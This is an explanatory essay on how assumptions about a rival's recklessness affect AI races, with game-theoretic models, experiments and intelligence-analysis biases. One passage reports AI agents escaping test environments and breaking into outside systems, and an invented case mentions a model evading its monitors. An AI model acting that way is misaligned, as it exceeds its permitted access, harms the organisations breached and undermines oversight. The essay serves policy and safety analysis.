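# How assumptions about a rival's recklessness affect AI races and safety investment

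## What is being assumed when a rival is called reckless?

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is the work of keeping AI systems from doing serious harm, whether through misuse or because they pursue goals their makers never intended. The companies that build the most capable systems are mostly American or Chinese, and many politicians and executives describe the competition among them as a race between the two countries. The goal they have in mind is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers in racing for AGI: a rival may overtake, the race may set off a war, and people may lose control of the systems.

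*Safety investment* is the time, staff and computing power a developer uses, and the delay it accepts, to make a system safe instead of making it more capable or releasing it sooner. A company that finishes a model in March and tests it for safety until May has invested two months. Rendall and colleagues argue that ignoring safety makes AGI both faster and easier to build, so anyone who wants to win the race has a reason to invest less in safety.

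People who argue for building AI faster usually point to a *rival*, meaning another state or developer competing for the same technological lead, and usually that rival is China. According to *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who head the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic, both say that a more democratic world depends on democratic countries building AGI before authoritarian ones. A blunter version of this argument recurs in the 2026 debate on slowing AI development. In the podcast episode *Nathan Goes to China*, the host of The Cognitive Revolution describes a "but China" endpoint, where somebody proposes a standard or a pause and somebody else answers that China does not care about safety, will never slow down, and would take advantage of any American restraint.

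### Four premises

Spoken quickly, this is one thought. It contains four separate premises:

1. The rival will not slow down.
2. The rival is close enough to take the lead.
3. The rival would accept greater risks than we would.
4. So our own restraint makes nobody safer.

Only the claim about greater risks concerns *recklessness*, a willingness to accept a risk of serious shared harm that a careful actor with the same information would refuse. The other claims can be true of a careful rival, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

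The evidence on whether a rival will slow down consists of its public statements, budgets, chip orders and, best of all, its behaviour when somebody else held back. Statements from China currently suggest that it will not. Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit?*, reported in July that Beijing had shown no sign of wanting to. In December Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, told a Hong Kong forum that "development is paramount", according to Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*. But a rival that refuses to slow down on request may still depend on others for its speed. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that American pacing would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to work from. Nobody seems to know how strong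 this dependence is. The blog post *America First* sensibly proposes measuring how much of each non-American release derives from the public capabilities of American models.

How close a rival is depends on how analysts measure its present ability, whether by test scores, chip counts or staff numbers. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States leads China by a few months in research and development but by about nine to one in computing power. Research does not speed up in proportion to computing power, so Parrack estimates that a leading American lab with 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart would do research about 1.9 times as fast. On these figures, China's best models are close to America's in ability, but China can run far fewer copies. Parrack adds that the lead is illusory if China can steal a model's trained parameters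 or copy its abilities by training on its outputs. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities the lead covers, how large it is and how long it will last, which anyone relying on the claim that a rival is close ought to settle first.

The claim that a rival would accept greater risks is a comparison, so it needs evidence about both sides. People often cite the rival's politics instead. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). This is a fear of what an autocracy would do with a system that works. A surveillance state might test its systems very carefully because it wants them to obey.

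The other shortcut is to take one's own carefulness for granted. Parrack reports that over the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped their test environments, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of such activity. It also cancelled a release, which is some evidence of caution. None of this is evidence about Chinese labs, but it does mean that a rival would have to behave worse than one might have assumed to count as the more reckless party.

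Even if all the evidence so far went against the rival, it would not follow that restraint makes nobody safer. An American system can injure Americans whatever happens in Beijing, and preventing that is a gain. Restraint may also slow a developer less than its critics fear. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months, a delay that a steadier pace might have avoided. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* goes further and calls the effect of safety measures on the race "so small that even the sign is uncertain". Restraint by the two leaders may also achieve little when the rival is blameless, if a third developer is careless and one accident anywhere is enough to harm everyone. Evidence on whether restraint helps therefore has to come from models of races and from cases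 in which one side held back, because the rival's character does not settle the question.

### What an analyst can estimate

An analyst studying a rival may be estimating any of four things, and errors arise when the analyst measures one but reports another. *Capability* is what the rival can build and run. *Intention to race* is whether it is trying to get there first. *Safety practice* is what it does to test, secure and hold back its systems, as opposed to what it says it does. *Tolerance of risk* is how large a chance of disaster it would knowingly accept for a given gain.

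Capability is the easiest to observe, though Rendall and colleagues caution that AI cannot be counted the way planes and missiles can. On intention, they do not yet see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They also do not see China behaving, "at any rate in public", as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, though a secret programme would look much the same from outside.

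*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists three aspects of safety practice: how carefully a developer trains a model, how well it can see what is happening inside the model, and whether it will hold the model back when something looks wrong. Outsiders can test a published model, but they cannot easily learn what its developer would do if something looked wrong.

Observers cannot see a developer's tolerance of risk directly, and they can easily misjudge it from the developer's conduct. Two developers might skip the same test, one because it knows the danger and wants to win the race, the other because it thinks the danger is imaginary or has no one who knows how to run the test. Better information might change the conduct of a developer that acts from ignorance, but not of one that knowingly accepts the danger. Tolerance also changes with circumstances. Rendall and colleagues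 argue that fear of a rival's decisive advantage could drive otherwise responsible actors to cut corners, so a developer that is careful when it feels secure may be less careful when it feels threatened.

The usual race argument assumes a rival that is both capable and careless, and evidence of one trait does not show that a rival has both. In one invented case, a capable but careful state laboratory with hundreds of thousands of advanced chips completes a model stronger than any competitor's. It holds the model back for four months while outside testers attack it, and abandons it when they find that it evades its monitors. In another, a start-up of twelve people is careless but weak: it is two years behind, and it puts its model's parameters on the internet the evening that training ends. Careless projects do exist. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of 72 AGI projects in 37 countries,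 several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

### Planning for the worst and believing it

A *worst-case assumption* treats the most dangerous plausible account of a rival as if it were the most likely one. A *most-likely estimate* is the account that the evidence best supports, given with a probability. Governments also plan for dangers from rivals without expecting them, much as a householder buys fire insurance without expecting a fire, and this can be prudent.

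Amodei's public position on China keeps planning for the bad case fairly separate from estimating what China is likely to do. *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网, reports that in September he warned that China could gain a geopolitical advantage if the United States sharply limited its own AI in the belief that China would slow too, and China did not. Any agreement would therefore need strict verification. AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports that he put the chances of China joining a global pause at "very low", but thought it more realistic that China would limit its own development because AI threatens the Communist Party's position. Verification is worth having whether the chance of cheating is 10% or 90%. Anyone who proposes dropping safety testing to move faster is assuming that the chance is high, and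 should give an estimate of it.

Anyone who assumes the worst about Chinese developers out of caution should also assume the worst about American software. Rendall and colleagues think people should guard against losing control of AI even if they consider it improbable, because of the harm it would do. Worst-case beliefs about a rival can also last for years without evidence, as the American fear of a nonexistent Soviet missile lead did in the late 1950s.

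*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. Checking it can help show when an assumption made for planning has become a belief. Suppose an analyst makes 20 forecasts that a particular foreign developer will release its next model without outside testing, and gives each a 70% chance. If about 14 come true, the analyst is well calibrated. Twelve or sixteen would not be worrying, since chance often produces a gap that size. If only eight come true, or 40%, the analyst has been overestimating the developer's carelessness.

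The test needs many forecasts whose outcomes are known, but the question of who builds AGI first will be settled only once. A forecaster can also be calibrated and nearly useless. If 40% of all releases go untested, a forecaster who says "40%" every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone identify which company to worry about.

### How the observer gets into the estimate

*Mirror imaging* means assuming that a rival thinks and behaves as you do. An American executive who believes that the first country to build AGI will dominate the century may assume that executives in Hangzhou believe it too. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) includes a passage in which the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes this. He argues that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that almost all the people promoting the stronger versions of the race story are in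 the West. People who make the race argument assume that the rival shares their goals but has none of their scruples. Both assumptions may be true, but the first needs evidence as much as the second.

Mirror imaging, or assuming that a rival thinks as you do, can reassure as well as alarm. Two developers can both commit to "safety" and mean different things by it. When a Chinese pledge proposed a testing system for AI models, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, saw "a surprising consensus" between leading developers in China and the United States. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) responds that outsiders looking for common ground should not overlook concerns rooted in how China views AI and its strategic importance.

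A *security dilemma* arises when the steps that one state takes for its own safety look threatening to a rival and provoke matching steps. For example, a country might build a missile shield because it fears attack. Its neighbour, which relies on being able to strike back, then fears that the country could strike first from behind the shield, and builds more missiles. Both have spent money and neither is safer. There is already an example in AI. The Chinese experts whom Qi (2026) quotes in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the state-run Global Times, regard both American calls to slow down and American refusals to do so as ways to contain China. Rendall and colleagues conclude that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to race once the story of a race takes hold. The belief that a rival is racing can therefore become true even if it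 was false at first.

### The cost of being wrong in either direction

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses "Regulation Sacrifice" to mean the belief that dismantling safety oversight will deliver security through AI dominance. Whether dismantling oversight improves security depends heavily on how dangerous the rival really is.

Suppose that only the first AGI matters. A country that invests in safety builds a system with a 5% chance of disaster and gets there first half the time. If it hurries, its system carries a 15% chance of disaster but comes first 80% of the time. The total risk then turns on the rival's system:

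| The country's choice | Total risk if the rival's system carries a 10% risk | Total risk if the rival's system carries a 40% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Invest in safety | 7.5% | 22.5% |
| Hurry | 14% | 20% |

Rushing is worthwhile only if the rival's system carries a risk above roughly 32%. A government that estimates that risk at 40% when it is really 10% throws away its safety investment and nearly doubles the danger to everyone, including itself. If it instead estimates 10% when the risk is really 40%, it faces a somewhat higher risk of disaster, and half the time it also falls behind a careless rival and suffers whatever loss of military and political power follows. The table omits that loss, which is a large part of Amodei's case against slowing down on the basis of trust.

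Other figures would change the threshold, but the assumption that only the first system matters affects the result more than any of them, and it favors hurrying the most. If every developer's system can cause the disaster, the rival's 40% risk remains no matter who comes first, and hurrying adds ten points to the country's own risk.

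## How does a belief about a rival change one's own safety investment?

The table of risks above gave a country two choices, to invest in safety or to hurry. A real developer also decides how much to hurry, and that depends on what it expects its rival to do. Researchers usually study this with game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on other people's decisions. Its central idea is the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which nobody could do better by changing only their own. Researchers can use it to calculate how much each side would invest in safety when each expects the other to cut corners, and what happens when one side is wrong to expect this.

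### The first race model

The literature on AI races starts with *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In its model, several teams compete to build an AI so powerful that each badly wants to build it first. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model, each team has a capability, based on its talent and money, and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, but a disaster leaves every team with nothing.

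A team and its competitors can always gain a little speed by giving up a little safety. *Racing to the precipice*, by Armstrong and colleagues, concludes that more teams and more enmity between them make a disaster more likely, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. The paper also reports a result that surprised them: the danger increases when teams know more about one another.

The assumption that the highest score always wins is strong, because real research involves luck and a team that is slightly behind sometimes wins. Under this assumption, if two equally capable teams choose the same safety level, either can turn a tie into a certain win by cutting its safety slightly. The other then does the same, and the cuts continue until neither has any safety left.

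### Adding luck

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, put luck into the model. Two states race to build a dangerous technology. State i has capability xᵢ and chooses safety sᵢ between 0 and 1, so its performance is kᵢ = xᵢ − sᵢ. Its chance of winning is

p = e^(m·kᵢ) / (e^(m·kᵢ) + e^(m·kⱼ))

where j is the rival and m is the *decisiveness* of the race, meaning how reliably better performance brings victory. If m is 0, the race is a coin toss. If m is 5, a state that leads by 0.2 in performance wins about 73% of the time. As m grows without limit, the better performer always wins, which is the case Armstrong and colleagues studied.

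The winner then uses the technology. It works with probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster that hits both states. Winning safely is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0. A safe victory for the rival is worth 1 − η, where η, the *enmity*, measures how much a state minds losing to this particular rival. State i's expected payoff is therefore

sᵢ·p + (1−η)·sⱼ·(1−p)

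Suppose state i considers a little more safety. Its gain is proportional to p, because the extra safety matters to it only if it wins. Its loss comes from being slower. The chance of winning falls at the rate m·p·(1−p), and each bit of lost chance costs the difference between winning and losing, sᵢ − (1−η)·sⱼ. At the best choice the gain and the loss are equal, which gives

sᵢ = (1−η)·sⱼ + 1/(m·(1−p))

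with a ceiling of 1. Emery-Xu and colleagues do not state the rule in this form, but it follows from their payoff. The chance p depends on sᵢ too, so one usually has to solve it numerically. For two equally capable states that choose the same safety, it simplifies to s = 2/(m·η). Safety is lower when the race is more decisive and when the states dislike each other more.

### A careful rival mistaken for a reckless one

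The figures in this example are new calculations from that rule, not results that Emery-Xu and colleagues published. If the two states are equally capable, with m = 5 and η = 0.5, each chooses a safety level of 0.80, and the risk of disaster is 20%.

Now suppose one state wrongly believes that its rival has chosen a safety investment of 0.20, when the rival is still investing 0.80. Given that belief, the state's best choice falls to about 0.38. This makes it much faster than its rival, so it wins about 89% of the time, with a system that is more likely than not to fail. The risk of disaster rises to about 57%.

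Believing that a rival is reckless lowers a state's own safety investment in two ways. It makes losing look worse, because a victory by a careless rival will probably end in disaster for everyone. It also makes the rival look faster, because a rival that skips safety work has more to spend on speed. When the effects are calculated separately, a state that expects a careless system from its rival but no extra speed chooses a safety investment of 0.67, and one that expects extra speed but a careful system chooses 0.62. Holding both beliefs lowers the investment to 0.38, a cut more than twice as large as either mistaken belief causes alone.

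Whether the cut was worth making depends on the rival's real conduct:

| The state's choice | Risk of disaster if the rival really chose 0.80 | Risk of disaster if the rival really chose 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps safety at 0.80 | 20% | 77% |
| Cuts safety to 0.38 | 57% | 75% |

If the rival really is reckless, cutting safety barely reduces the danger, because two unsafe systems are now racing instead of one. It does raise the state's chance of winning from about 5% to 29%. If the rival is careful, mistakenly cutting safety nearly triples the danger. It also lowers the state's own expected payoff from 0.60 to 0.38, even though the state now usually wins.

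If the rival then notices its competitor's safety investment of 0.38, its own best choice falls from 0.80 to about 0.50, and the risk of disaster rises slightly to 58%. The rival has now moved halfway towards the recklessness that the first state imagined. An observer who saw only this cut might conclude that the first state's suspicion had been sound.

In this model, safety investment can recover after a false alarm. If the first state sees that its rival is at 0.50, its best choice is 0.58. The rival replies with 0.64, the first state then chooses 0.68, and the two climb back towards 0.80. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that when both states know each other's capabilities, there is only one equilibrium in which neither state chooses at random, so a false alarm cannot leave them stuck at another. But recovery takes several rounds of accurate observation, and in the original model each state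 chooses only once. A state that learns the truth after finishing its system can no longer change how much it invested in that system's safety.

### Beliefs that observation does not correct

The model represents a state's belief about what its rival would do after winning as enmity, η. If both states come to think that losing would be considerably worse, and η rises from 0.5 to 0.8, equilibrium safety falls from 0.80 to 0.50 and the risk of disaster rises to 50%. Perfect inspection of each other's laboratories would not reduce this risk, because neither state is mistaken about the other's safety practices. Amodei's fear of AI in authoritarian hands is a belief of this kind. Even if justified, it could reduce safety investment on both sides.

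Emery-Xu and colleagues also let states differ in how much they mind a disaster. Citing research on military casualties, they assume that democracies mind more than autocracies. In their model, an autocracy then cuts corners, and a democracy racing against it chooses less safety than it would against another democracy. This is a mathematical version of the "but China" argument, and it shows that the argument is coherent. But because the model assumes the autocracy's carelessness, it isn't evidence that a given autocracy is careless about AI.

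In another extension, the loser's system can also add to the danger, as in the last case above. When enmity is high, this makes the states less careful, because part of each state's safety effort now protects a world in which its rival has won. Competing states may therefore hurry even though hurrying adds more to the total risk when every system is dangerous.

### Seeing capabilities is different from seeing safety

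In the worked example, seeing the rival's safety choices helped, but seeing its capabilities can raise or lower the risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare races in which the states know both sides' capabilities, only their own, or neither. Two states that learn they are far apart can relax because the one behind is unlikely to win, but if they learn they are nearly even, they cut safety sharply.

Which effect is stronger depends on how decisive the race is. In simulations with high enmity (η = 0.9), public knowledge of capabilities was safer than private knowledge when decisiveness (m) was below about 6, and more dangerous above it. This explains why Armstrong and colleagues, who assumed a perfectly decisive race, found that information added to the danger. The safest case was usually the one in which states did not know even their own capability, because they could not tell whether cutting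 corners would be worth the risk. This finding is of little practical use to a government that already tracks its own chips.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the point with the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957. The launch revealed that the two superpowers were close in capability and prompted President Eisenhower to speed up an American satellite programme that he had allowed to lag. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret, and no race with its rivals followed. Both cases fit the model, but the researchers chose them as illustrations, and other explanations also fit.

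The size of the gap between racers may also matter. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) models how states' willingness to cut corners depends on their relative knowledge, their enmity and how much performance they lose by being safe. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, an earlier version of that work found that a wide gap raises the risk between bitter enemies and lowers it between milder rivals. Overestimating how far ahead or behind a rival is could therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on how hostile the two are.

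### When a belief decides whether there is a race

In the models so far, the race has one finish line and each side makes one choice. Real developers can speed up, slow down and watch what the other does. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) models two firms that continually adjust their speed, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a full race). A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with, rises at a steady speed g. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good, and the risk does not fall as that firm moves further above the threshold. A firm's profits grow at the rate α with its own capability and shrink at the rate β with its rival's.

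The firms can also *pace*, advancing exactly as fast as safety does. Whether they race or pace depends mainly on the *effective hazard*, the constant rate of disaster that would be as bad for them as the changing risk they would face if they raced from the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh find two cutoffs for this hazard, (1−g)(α−β) and (1−g)α. With their illustrative values of α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

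When the danger is below 0.5, each firm races even if it is certain that the other is careful, because racing guarantees it higher profits than pacing, whatever the rival does. Better intelligence about the rival would therefore not change its choice. Above 1, racing by both firms at all times is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm in the lead gains by pacing for a while and avoiding the risk, even against a rival that never slows down. Expecting the rival to race is then not enough to sustain a race that starts near the threshold.

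Between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and each firm's expectations of the other can determine which one occurs. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with an effective hazard of 0.9, in which two firms that both race from the threshold each earn about 0.345 per unit of current profit. The paper's formulas give 0.40 if both pace, about 16% more. But a firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396, under 2% less than if it had raced from the start, and that loss is enough to stop it from slowing down first.

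Unlike in the worked example, observing the rival does not help here. If both firms expect a race, both race, and each sees the other do what it predicted. A forecast that the rival would never slow down would be accurate, even though the rival would have slowed down if it had expected the same in return. Only evidence of how the rival responds to restraint could expose the mistake, and a record of two firms racing cannot contain that evidence.

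Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their work. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that see each other's models only at deployment, some time after they are built. A firm can then race in secret and gain a lasting lead before its rival finds out. In the middle range of danger, and as long as the hazard never climbs too high, firms can keep pacing only if the delay is short enough. At high hazards, pacing can survive any delay. Fudenberg and Koh therefore favour letting outside evaluators track unreleased models. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that secrecy could sometimes be safer, but the states in their model choose only once, so they cannot respond if a rival cheats.

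Even where pacing can be an equilibrium, the firms may still race if their capabilities are already far above the safety threshold, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the two firms are identical and that safety research moves at a fixed speed. They think their results might apply to the United States and China, but they modelled profit-seeking companies.

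*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much bleaker conclusion. In its model, the advantage of being first makes players deploy early, as if there were no risk, however large the shared catastrophe would be. This contradicts both the intuition that enough danger eventually restrains everybody and Fudenberg and Koh's upper region. The disagreement probably depends on whether one player's restraint can change what happens next. A player has something to gain from pausing if that lowers the danger for a while or leads the rival to pause too, but not if it is certain that the rival will deploy an equally dangerous system anyway.

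*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much one developer's restraint might achieve through delay alone, with safety research held fixed. In its model, three laboratories race through the period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing the best human scientists, which takes them 18 months. A common limit on the computing power each may spend on making models more capable would extend this to 69 months and reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. If only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down part of the way, and the industry gets much less of the benefit.

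In Gan's calibration, most of the racing comes from the contest to be first. Removing that contest before anything else closes over 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. In a milder scenario, with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, removing it closes 69% of the gap. The 18 months and the 75% are judgments from an AI Futures Project scenario, not measurements, so the comparisons are more useful than the numbers.

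### A small chance that the rival will never stop

A government might accept that its rival is probably reasonable and still race because of the small chance that it isn't. This fear can spread. Suppose two countries may each be one of many types, and everyone knows how common each type is. Five per cent of types will race no matter what. Another 10% would prefer that nobody raced, but will race if they see at least a 5% chance that the other side will, so 15% race. A further 20% will race if the chance is at least 15%, which brings the total to 35%. If the next 30% will race at a 35% chance, and everyone else at 65%, then every type races, although 95% of them would have preferred mutual restraint.

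These numbers are invented, and the chain breaks easily. If the second group would race only at a 10% chance, the process stops at the original 5%. How far it spreads depends on how many otherwise peaceful types would race on a slight suspicion, which depends on how bad a race is compared with being left behind.

An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026), examines that trade-off for AI. Two firms each decide when to stop advancing for good, and each finds out only after a delay that the other has stopped. Each fears that its rival may be a "crazy type" that never stops. The paper deals with a stage at which the danger is already great enough that each firm would want to stop if the other did. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is intermediate, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. When trust is high, two rational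 firms are unlikely to race forever.

Firms can stop racing with little trust in each other. With the paper's illustrative figures and an average detection delay of two periods, the formulas imply that joint stopping becomes possible once each firm thinks there is about a 9% chance that its rival is rational, rather than a type that will never stop. At about 17%, endless racing is no longer an equilibrium. These figures assume a hazard rate of 1, which makes continued racing almost certainly ruinous. With a hazard rate of 0.6, the second threshold rises from 17% to 38%. Racing because of a slight fear that the rival is fanatical therefore makes most sense to people who think the technology is not very dangerous.

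Detecting a rival's stop somewhat faster can undo an agreement to stop. Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 periods on average to arrive, both firms can agree to stop together. With faster news, each is tempted to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped, and the agreement collapses. Once the average delay falls below about 0.6 periods, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a rational rival will follow almost immediately. Nobody knows where real AI developers would fall on this scale.

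Expecting too much restraint can also do harm. If a firm thinks its rival is about to stop, carrying on looks more profitable, because the firm would then pull ahead. Fudenberg and Koh show that even rational firms with perfect information may advance as far as a firm that keeps making this mistake. The rational firms can't go further, because each knows that if it stopped, the other would see this and stop too.

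### What people do in an experimental race

All these results assume that the players calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people actually behave in a simplified race similar to the one in *To regulate or not* (2019), where safe developers pay a cost and advance more slowly, and unsafe ones bear a personal risk. They recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. The main analysis covers 338 people and 2,888 decisions.

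In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, on top of small payments for each round. Unsafe moves increased the risk that the winner would suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. For a player who always chose Unsafe, that risk reached a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

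The researchers' two main preregistered predictions were that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that a person's general taste for gambling would predict Unsafe moves. The data supported neither. Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups, and their choices in a separate gambling task did not predict how they raced. A group with a 10% maximum risk, added later, chose Unsafe 64% of the time.

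In analyses that the researchers devised afterwards, a player was more likely to choose Unsafe if the opponent had just done so. For a player who had just played Safe and was at an average distance from the opponent, the odds were about 1.8 times as high (coefficient 0.607). The payments for a single round cannot explain this, because Unsafe earned 1.4 points more than Safe whatever the opponent did. Players may have feared losing the prize or been retaliating. The size of the effect is uncertain. In the type of statistical model that the researchers had preregistered, the coefficient was only 0.282, or about 1.3 times the odds, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

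Falling behind also mattered, though less than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for each step they were behind. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first moves. After a player's own Unsafe move, the pattern reversed slightly, and players who were ahead were somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe again.

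The experiment supports the idea that unsafe conduct spreads from one competitor to another, but it did not test mistaken beliefs, because players saw every move their opponent made. Players reported in a final questionnaire what they had expected their opponent to do, but the published regressions do not use their answers. A closer test would give some players a false or exaggerated report about their opponent, then measure how much safety they gave up and whether they restored it after seeing the truth.

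The danger in the experiment was also private, since a setback hurt only a winner who had played Unsafe. In the formal models, a rival's carelessness is frightening because a disaster harms everyone. People might be more careful when both could lose everything, or each might leave the caution to the other.

Wargames come closer to the real setting. Participants play governments and AI companies over several hours, and can negotiate, hide their progress and react to crises. These exercises are good at uncovering moves that a modeller had not thought of. They are poor evidence of how often a race would occur, because the designers decide how decisive a lead is and how much each side can see, and the formal results depend on both. For example, participants will race a lot if the rules give the first developer control of the world.

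Neither kind of study can show how a state would behave. The experiment's participants were anonymous individuals playing for a few pounds, and 44% were from South Africa. Wargame players may know a great deal about policy, but they do not have to answer for a disaster or face an election. A government acts through ministries, intelligence agencies, legislatures and companies, which might correct a leader's exaggerated fear of a rival or have their own reasons to encourage it.

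## Why do estimates of a rival lean toward the worst case?

Governments learn about rivals largely from officials who turn patchy evidence into judgments. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed more than 60,000 judgments by about 2,000 national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partner countries. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives, meaning they believed things were true when they weren't. They showed the same biases as the general public despite having strong reasons to be accurate.

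A false positive can be about something that isn't alarming. An official who wrongly believes that a rival had a good harvest has made the same kind of mistake as one who wrongly believes that the rival is preparing for war. Beliefs about rivals lean toward the alarming side because of other pressures.

### Unequal penalties

An analyst who fails to warn of an attack can expect an inquiry, while one who warns of an attack that never comes may escape notice and can always suggest that the warning prevented it. According to the CIA's *Strategic Warning*, neither the agency's analysts nor their critics keep a scorecard of successful warnings, but failures to warn have brought critical reviews from inside and outside the agency.

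Suppose that missing a real threat hurts an analyst's reputation and career eight times as much as raising a false alarm. The analyst then does best to warn whenever the chance of the threat is above one in nine, or about 11%. If the analyst warns of ten threats that each have a 20% chance of being real, about eight of the warnings will be false alarms, even though all ten were sensible.

A government can reason in the same way. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a foreign developer will release an untested model that can break into hospital networks. An attack on unprotected hospitals would cost £100 million, and protecting them fully would cost £10 million. The expected loss from doing nothing is £20 million, so the government should pay for the protection. It should do so whenever the chance is above 10%, even if it thinks a release is unlikely.

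Suppose someone now proposes that a domestic developer skip safety tests to get a defensive model out first, adding £50 million in expected accident costs. If the threat has a 20% probability, this is a bad bargain, because it costs £50 million to avoid an expected loss of £20 million. At 80%, the expected loss is £80 million and the bargain is a good one. The cheap protection was worth buying at either probability, so having bought it is no reason to believe the higher one. Officials go wrong when they remember that they acted on the threat but forget how likely they thought it was.

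Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, propose measures of accuracy that separate probabilities from value judgments, such as which mistake would be worse. They also point out that critics blame agencies for false alarms as well as misses. Critics blamed American agencies for missing the attacks of September 2001, and soon afterwards for finding Iraqi weapons that did not exist. Analysts had more reason to fear a miss in 2002 and a false alarm in 2005, so blame probably pushes estimates toward the worst case most strongly just after a miss.

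### Secrecy and bluff

Searching a secretive country and finding nothing is weak evidence that there is nothing to find. Suppose an analyst initially sees a 20% chance that a foreign laboratory is reckless, and thinks a reckless laboratory would hide the signs nine times out of ten. If a careful laboratory would never show such signs, finding none should lower the analyst's estimate only to about 18%. The analyst should stay almost as suspicious as before, but has no reason to become more so.

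Silence is a reason to suspect a laboratory when careful laboratories usually have something to show. If half of them publish their safety tests and this one has published nothing, the chance that it is reckless rises to 31%. The analyst therefore needs to know how often careful laboratories in that country stay silent, but will often have to guess.

Secrecy also leads people to give too much weight to the few who claim to know what a rival is doing. An article on the defence site War on the Rocks lists the West's heavy reliance on one unreliable Iraqi defector for claims about weapons of mass destruction as an intelligence failure. Rivals may also bluff, as Soviet leaders did about their missiles in the late 1950s. An AI company seeking investors has a similar motive to exaggerate what its models can do.

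A rival with good intentions may do too little to prove them, because people overestimate how well others can tell what they intend. Kahneman and Renshon (2009), in *Hawkish Biases*, give the example of Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state during the Korean War. Acheson thought China had no reason to feel threatened when American and allied forces advanced to its border at the Yalu River. China had warned that it would intervene, and it then sent almost 800,000 troops.

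### Character and circumstance

People tend to explain others' actions by their character and neglect their situation. Psychologists call this the *fundamental attribution error*. In a 1967 experiment that Kahneman and Renshon describe, people read essays for or against Fidel Castro and guessed what each writer really thought. Even when they knew the writer had not chosen which side to argue, they judged the writer's opinion mostly by the essay.

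The error reverses when a disliked person does something good. In interviews, political activists in Egypt, Israel, Jordan, Lebanon and Syria attributed an adversary's hostile acts to its character and its friendly acts to circumstances. An American observer who reasoned this way would blame competitive pressure if an American laboratory skipped a safety test, but would blame character if a Chinese laboratory did. If the Chinese laboratory instead delayed a release, the observer would assume it was short of chips, so the delay would not improve its reputation.

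Thinking harder about a rival's motives does not necessarily reduce suspicion. In one study that Kahneman and Renshon cite, people who spent several minutes imagining the motives of their partners in a computer game became more suspicious of them. Renshon told Harvard Magazine that teaching people about the attribution error had made it worse in one experiment, but that a warning about overconfidence had helped negotiators in another.

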